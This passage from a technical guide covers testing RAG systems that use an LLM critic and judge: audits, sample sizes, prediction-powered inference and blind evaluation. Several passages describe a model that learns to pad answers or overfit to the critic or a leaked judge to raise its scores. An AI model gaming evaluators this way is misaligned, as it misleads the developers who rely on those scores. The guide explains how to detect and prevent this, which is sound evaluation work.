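Auditing 1% of prompts barely reduces the benefit of padding, from 0.13 to 0.12. Auditing 10% roughly halves it, to 0.07. Padding would stop being beneficial only if people audited more than 21% of the prompts.

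Giving audited prompts more weight reduces the number of audits needed. If each counts ten times as much as an ordinary prompt, training stops rewarding padding once people audit about 2.5% of prompts. The disadvantage is that a few human verdicts, including any mistaken ones, then have a large effect on the model. People also need to score every answer in a group, because training compares the answers within it. Mixing human and automatic scores there could reward an answer merely because the critic, which is more generous, scored it.

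The calculation assumes that the auditors notice the fault. Auditors who check only whether each sentence is true will approve the padding, as the critic did, and more audits of this kind won't correct the reward. Auditors who compare the answer with the outdated register page will likewise reward the March closing date. To correct these errors, auditors need to see the question and check sources that the critic didn't use.

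## A test plan for a system with a critic

Human ratings are too expensive to collect for every answer, so a developer has to decide before the test what to measure and where to use them. A workable order is:

1. Choose the measures, and the smallest gain that would justify the critic's cost.
2. Have people label claims from the system's own answers, and test the critic on them.
3. Run the system with and without the critic on the same questions.
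4. Score both versions with the critic, a held-out judge and human raters.
5. Compare the three gains.
6. After each round of tuning, repeat the comparison on fresh questions.

### How large a gain, and how many questions

The test should measure accuracy, faithfulness and declined answers separately, because a critic can improve one while making another worse. The smallest gain worth having depends on what the critic costs and how much errors matter. A gain of three percentage points in accuracy might justify doubling the price of an answer in a medical product but not in a film guide. Writing down the minimum gain before the test keeps developers from lowering it to fit the result.

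In an invented example, human raters judge a system's drafts and final answers to 200 questions. The critic fixes 16 wrong answers and breaks 10 right ones, a gain of 6 in 200, or 3 points. If g is the gain, d the share of answers that change between right and wrong, and n the number of questions, the 95% interval is roughly

g ± 1.96·√((d − g²)/n).

Here g is 0.03 and d is 26/200, or 0.13, so the interval runs from about −2 to +8 points, and the critic might well be doing harm. With the same proportions in 800 pairs (64 fixed, 40 broken), the interval runs from about +0.5 to +5.5 points. The critic is then probably not doing harm, but the true gain could still be too small to justify using it.

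A developer can also calculate how large the test must be to detect the smallest worthwhile gain, g. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when the true gain is g, the test needs about 7.84·(d − g²)/g² pairs, where d is the share of pairs in which exactly one of the two answers is correct.

| True gain | Pairs needed if 13% of answers change between right and wrong | Pairs needed if 5% do |
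|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 400 | 150 |
| 3 points | 1,120 | 430 |
| 2 points | 2,540 | 970 |
| 1 point | 10,200 | 3,900 |

With 200 pairs, the test in the example would detect a true gain of 3 points only about 22% of the time.

Raters need to compare only the pairs in which the answers differ. Suppose the critic flagged 50 of the 200 drafts and the system rewrote only those. The other 150 answers are identical in both versions and cannot contribute to the gain, so raters compare 50 pairs, or 200 in the larger test. To calculate the average gain, the developer still divides by the total number of questions. Estimating overall accuracy also requires ratings for a sample of the unchanged answers. Both versions must start from the same saved drafts, because a control that writes every answer afresh would leave raters with all the pairs to compare.

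### Testing the critic by itself

The labelled claims should come from the system's own drafts, since planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. The labellers shouldn't see the critic's verdicts, which might influence them.

When unsupported claims are rare, a random sample contains few of them, so it is usually better to sample flagged and unflagged claims separately. Suppose a critic flags 400 of 2,000 claims. People label 100 of the flagged claims and find 40 unsupported, then label 100 of the unflagged ones and find 2 unsupported. Scaled up to all 2,000 claims, the estimate is that the critic caught 160 unsupported claims and missed 32, for a recall of 83%.

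The recall figure is much less certain than it looks. Finding 2 unsupported claims in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. At 7%, the 1,600 unflagged claims would include 112 misses and recall would be only 59%, while at 0.2% recall would be 98%. If people label 500 unflagged claims and find 10 unsupported, the range for recall narrows to about 73% to 91%. Most of the labelling effort should therefore go to unflagged claims, although developers may be more tempted to inspect the flagged ones.

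A critic that chooses between whole answers needs a different test, which measures its selection error on pairs of answers that people have ranked. If the critic does badly on either test, there is little point in running the full comparison.

### Comparing the three gains

The full comparison should include the controls for computation and retrieval described earlier, or it won't show whether the critique caused the gain. The judge's model, version and prompt should stay the same throughout. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that changing only the evaluator can change the score for the same answers. The guidelines in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) likewise recommend using one judge configuration for all the systems being compared, and validating its scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

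Raters should see the answers in random order, without knowing which version produced them. They need the retrieved passages to assess faithfulness and other sources to assess accuracy. It helps to have two people rate some of the answers independently. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, note that rating criteria often allow more than one valid interpretation, yet evaluators usually combine several ratings into one "gold" label. If raters disagree about what counts as a correct answer, an LLM judge that disagrees with the combined label isn't necessarily wrong.

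These are the invented results for the same 200 questions.

| Scored by | Drafts that pass | Final answers that pass | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic | 75.0% | 95.0% | +20.0 |
| Held-out judge | 79.5% | 87.0% | +7.5 |
| Human raters | 78.0% | 81.0% | +3.0 |

The critic's score will almost certainly show the largest gain, because the system rewrote exactly the drafts that the critic scored poorly. A gap between the critic's gain and the judge's therefore does not prove a problem. A gap that widens from one round of tuning to the next is more worrying, since the system is then getting better at passing the critic without a matching gain elsewhere.

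The gap between the judge and the raters is more serious. If a judge passes a share r of right answers and a share w of wrong ones, and these shares are the same for drafts and rewritten answers, a true gain of g should appear as (r − w)·g. For example, a judge that passes 90% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones would pass about 79.5% of these drafts, and should show a true gain of 3 points as only 1.4. An imperfect judge of this kind therefore understates gains. A judge that shows a gain of 7.5 points when people find 3 is probably more lenient towards the rewritten answers than towards the drafts, perhaps because it shares the critic's criteria or some of its mistakes.

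The 4.5-point gap could also be due to chance. Its interval would run from about −0.4 to +9.4 if the judge's labels matched 12 of the raters' 16 fixes and 4 of their 10 breaks, and it labelled one other break as a fix and found 9 fixes and 3 breaks where the raters found no change. With 800 pairs in the same proportions, the interval would be about 2 to 7. A test too small to confirm a gain is often too small to confirm overfitting as well.

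The answers can show how the system is satisfying the critic. For both versions, the developer should record the number of claims, the length of the answers, the share of claims relevant to the question and the number of declined questions. If precision rises while the number of supported claims falls, the critic may be deleting good material. If the number of supported claims rises while the relevant share falls, the system is padding its answers. Shorter answers can still be better, as with the all-or-nothing reward that mostly removed errors. These counts can therefore help raters choose which answers to check, but they can't replace the raters.

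Scores near the maximum also barely separate the versions, as with AutoARGUE's scores for CRUCIBLE's filtered reports. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that a language model that writes an evaluation's correct answers limits the performance that the evaluation can measure. A system more accurate than the model will lose marks wherever they disagree. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026), Dietz adds that this limit applies even if the judge and the system have nothing in common, because the judge can distinguish answers only on points that it recognises as relevant. Harder questions may spread the scores out. If they don't, the developer needs human ratings to choose between the versions.

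### Correcting a judge with a small audit

A judge can score thousands of answers but may be biased, while people can rate perhaps a few hundred. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two. The judge scores everything, people rate a random sample, and the average difference between the human and judge scores on that sample corrects the judge's average:

estimate = (judge's average on N answers) + (average of human score minus judge score on n audited answers).

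Suppose the judge passes 86% of 2,000 answers. People and the judge both assess another 200 answers from the same pool, and people pass 78% while the judge passes 84%. The estimated share of answers that people would pass is 86 + (78 − 84) = 80%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for any sample sizes if the two samples are independent. Its variance has two parts,

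variance = var(judge score)/N + var(human score − judge score)/n.

The first part is close to zero when N is large, and the second depends on how often the judge and the raters disagree. If they disagree on 24 of the 200 audited answers, the 95% interval is 75% to 85%, compared with 72% to 84% from the 200 human ratings alone. Matching the narrower interval without the judge would take about 270 human ratings, so the judge reduces the number needed by about a quarter in this example.

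*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) applies PPI to RAG. It uses a language model to write questions and answers from a document collection, including deliberately bad ones, and trains three small judges on them. The judges assess whether a passage is relevant to the question, whether the answer is faithful to the passage, and whether the answer is relevant. PPI then corrects their scores using about 150 or more human-labelled examples. The paper reports that this took 78% fewer annotations than the baseline approach, and that its estimates of hallucination on a dataset of real attributions were within 2.5 percentage points of the truth.

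That saving is much larger than the quarter in the invented example, and a developer shouldn't count on it. The main tests used mock systems with success rates from 70% to 90%, in steps of 2.5 points. The researchers made them by mixing correct examples with passages and answers taken from elsewhere. An answer borrowed from another passage is probably easier to reject than a subtle mistake in a current model's answer. The tests on mock systems didn't cover faithfulness, because their datasets had no human-labelled hallucinations.

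ARES uses one labelled set to correct the scores of every system, which is safe only if the judge makes the same mistakes about all of them. A critic changes what kinds of mistakes remain, so the audit needs fresh ratings of both the drafts and the final answers. ARES also uses the labelled set to decide when to stop training its judges, so they may do slightly better on those examples than on others, which would make the correction too small. Using a separate set for each purpose avoids this.

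With a critic, the correction applies to the gain from revision. Each question counts +1 if revision fixed the answer, −1 if it broke it and 0 otherwise, with separate counts for the raters' and the judge's verdicts. In the 200 pairs, the gain was 3.0 points by the raters' verdicts and 7.5 by the judge's. If the judge's verdicts give a gain of 7.0 points on 2,000 further questions, the corrected gain is 7.0 + (3.0 − 7.5) = 2.5 points.

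| Estimate of the gain (invented) | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of 200 pairs | +3.0 | −2.0 to +8.0 |
| PPI | +2.5 | −2.6 to +7.6 |
| PPI with a weighted judge | +2.8 | −1.5 to +7.0 |

Plain PPI made the interval slightly wider here, although the judge and the raters agreed on 178 of the 200 questions. On 162 of those questions they agreed that nothing had changed, and that kind of agreement adds little information about the gain.

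The last row uses PPI++, a refinement that multiplies the judge's scores by a weight estimated from the data, about 0.47 here. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that the weight is near 0 when the judge adds nothing and near 1 when it is accurate, so with enough data the method should never be less powerful than the human ratings alone. The paper simulated several judge biases together in cases where the systems did not truly differ. Ordinary tests on uncorrected judge scores produced false positives, while the corrected tests kept their intended error rate. PPI does badly with very few labels, and the paper's software does not report judge statistics with fewer than 15, which is a minimum for valid statistics rather than a recommended sample size. With 15 audited pairs, the interval in this example would be about 15 points either side.

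PPI depends on how the developer chooses which answers to audit. Most work in this area assumes a sampling scheme fixed in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). If people audit only answers that look suspicious, the average correction will be wrong for the rest, unless the developer reweights the audited answers. PPI corrects the judge's scores only towards the raters' scores, so the corrected score will include any mistakes the raters make.

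A simpler procedure may work just as well. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends first using the automatic scores to organise the sample for human rating, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result after accounting for the full cost of the evaluation. For example, a developer could group the pairs by how much the judge's score changed, have people rate some from each group, and weight each group's results by its size.

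### Fresh questions after each round

Each round of tuning on the same test makes that test less informative. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of the critic's prompt on the same 200 questions, and none of them has any real effect. Each measured gain has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so if the ten results were independent, the best would show a gain of about 3.9 points on average. Because the results come from the same drafts, they are correlated and the best gain would be somewhat smaller, but still large enough to make the critic seem worthwhile.

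The developer can tune on one set of questions and hold back several others, using one for each important decision. A set is no longer fresh once its results have influenced a change. Fresh questions also need fresh human ratings, because the old ratings were of an earlier system's answers. Dietz makes the same point about whole fields, arguing that a judge's measured agreement with people becomes outdated as developers adopt the judge's methods.

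The system needs a retest when its underlying model changes, even if the critic stays the same. In the example, the critic fixed 16 of 44 wrong drafts and broke 10 of 156 right ones. At those rates, a system that started at 90% accuracy instead of 78% would lose about 2 points.

### Safeguards and their costs

In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) list 14 ways evaluation with model judges can fail, including judging a new method only on old systems, and propose tests and guardrails for them. The evidence for the common safeguards is uneven.

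**Judges from several families.** *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* recommends several judges to reduce each model's preference for its own family, and suggests reporting how their scores are distributed. But averaging removes only the errors that the judges don't share. If k judges are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

independent judges. At the correlation of 0.42 that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found between frontier models from different providers, three judges are worth 1.6 independent ones and ten are worth 2.1, and no number of them would be worth more than 2.4. A bias that all of them share remains in full. A second judge is therefore often useful, mainly because disagreement shows people which answers to read, but money for a fifth would be better spent on human ratings.

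A developer can also build the same panel into the system. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an article from the University of New Hampshire, argues that this applies to every safeguard on the evaluator's side, including varied prompts and hidden labels, and that only human judgment stays outside the system. The claim about human judgment is a little too strong, since developers train models on human ratings too. Collecting the ratings after the system is final protects the test, because developers can't train on ratings that don't exist yet.

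**Human-written nuggets.** The critic and the judge may both miss a fact that a specialist would insist on. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), Dietz describes a prototype in which people decide what a good answer must contain and a model only searches for it. An expert reads anonymised answers in random order, highlights text or writes a note to create a nugget, and marks it as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. A model then rewords the nugget and shows which answers it would match, so the expert can revise it. In the drug trial, "closed on 3 March" could be a nugget to avoid, and an answer with that date would lose marks even with a perfect citation.

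The expert goes first because people who check a model's proposals tend to approve them. Pradeep and colleagues used the cheaper, opposite order, in which assessors edit lists that a model has drafted. However, Dietz's paper describes a tool and doesn't test whether the tool produces better evaluations. Experts who take their nuggets from the systems' answers may miss facts that every system left out, so they should also read some sources.

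*Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, also from New Hampshire, cites the CRUCIBLE experiment as showing that nuggets are an effective safeguard when no AI has generated them. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the assessors' list contained things CRUCIBLE hadn't predicted, since CRUCIBLE's measured nugget recall rose when it received the list. But the experiment didn't compare human nuggets with machine-written ones, and the human list stopped protecting the evaluation as soon as it leaked.

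**Secrecy and blind evaluation.** In the same experiment, access to the judge's prompts had a smaller effect than access to the nuggets, so it is more important to keep the nuggets secret. Prompts are also harder to protect, because a developer may write a similar one without having seen the original. Dietz and colleagues recommend sharing test collections through platforms that let people run an evaluation without seeing its contents.

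TREC Auto-Judge does this for the judges themselves. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers collect the answers that RAG systems submitted to other TREC tracks and remove the teams' names. Participants' judges score the answers before the human assessments are available, and the organisers keep those assessments secret until the evaluation ends. The judges' models therefore can't have learned the human labels in training, although the topics may have been familiar. Participants can submit their judge as code to the TIRA platform, which can later rerun it on new answers or with a newer model.

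The pilot used answers from TREC 2025. Farzi and colleagues tested simple prompts with two older open models. They also tested a baseline without a language model, which scored answers by their length and the words they shared with the query. The table shows Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking of systems and the official one.

| Judge | DRAGUN (reports on the credibility of news) | RAG (strict vital recall) | RAGTIME (nugget coverage) |
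|---|---|---|---|
| Word and length statistics | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

On the RAG track, the better model ordered about three-quarters of the system pairs the same way as the official ranking. A version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking was only 0.33. On DRAGUN, both models did worse than the word statistics, so a judge that works on one task needs to be checked again on the next. The highest figures were for RAGTIME, but they partly measure agreement between models, since the official scores came from AutoARGUE running on Llama 3.3.

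These judges were proofs of concept, and stronger ones may do better. TREC Auto-Judge extended the submission deadline for its first full track to 14 October 2026, and the human assessments are due after the TREC conference. The pilot does not compare blind evaluation with open evaluation, so the case for blind evaluation still depends on experiments such as CRUCIBLE that show the effects leaks can have.

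Secrecy makes results harder to reproduce. Outsiders can't find a mistaken nugget, rerun the scoring or tell whether the prompt biased the scores towards one kind of answer. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* recommends that researchers publish the judge's exact model version, prompt and settings, but a developer could use the same details to build the judge into a system. A reasonable compromise is to keep the current questions, nuggets and judge prompt from the people who tune the system, then publish them when a new set replaces them. Others can then check the old result, though the published set is no longer useful for testing new systems.
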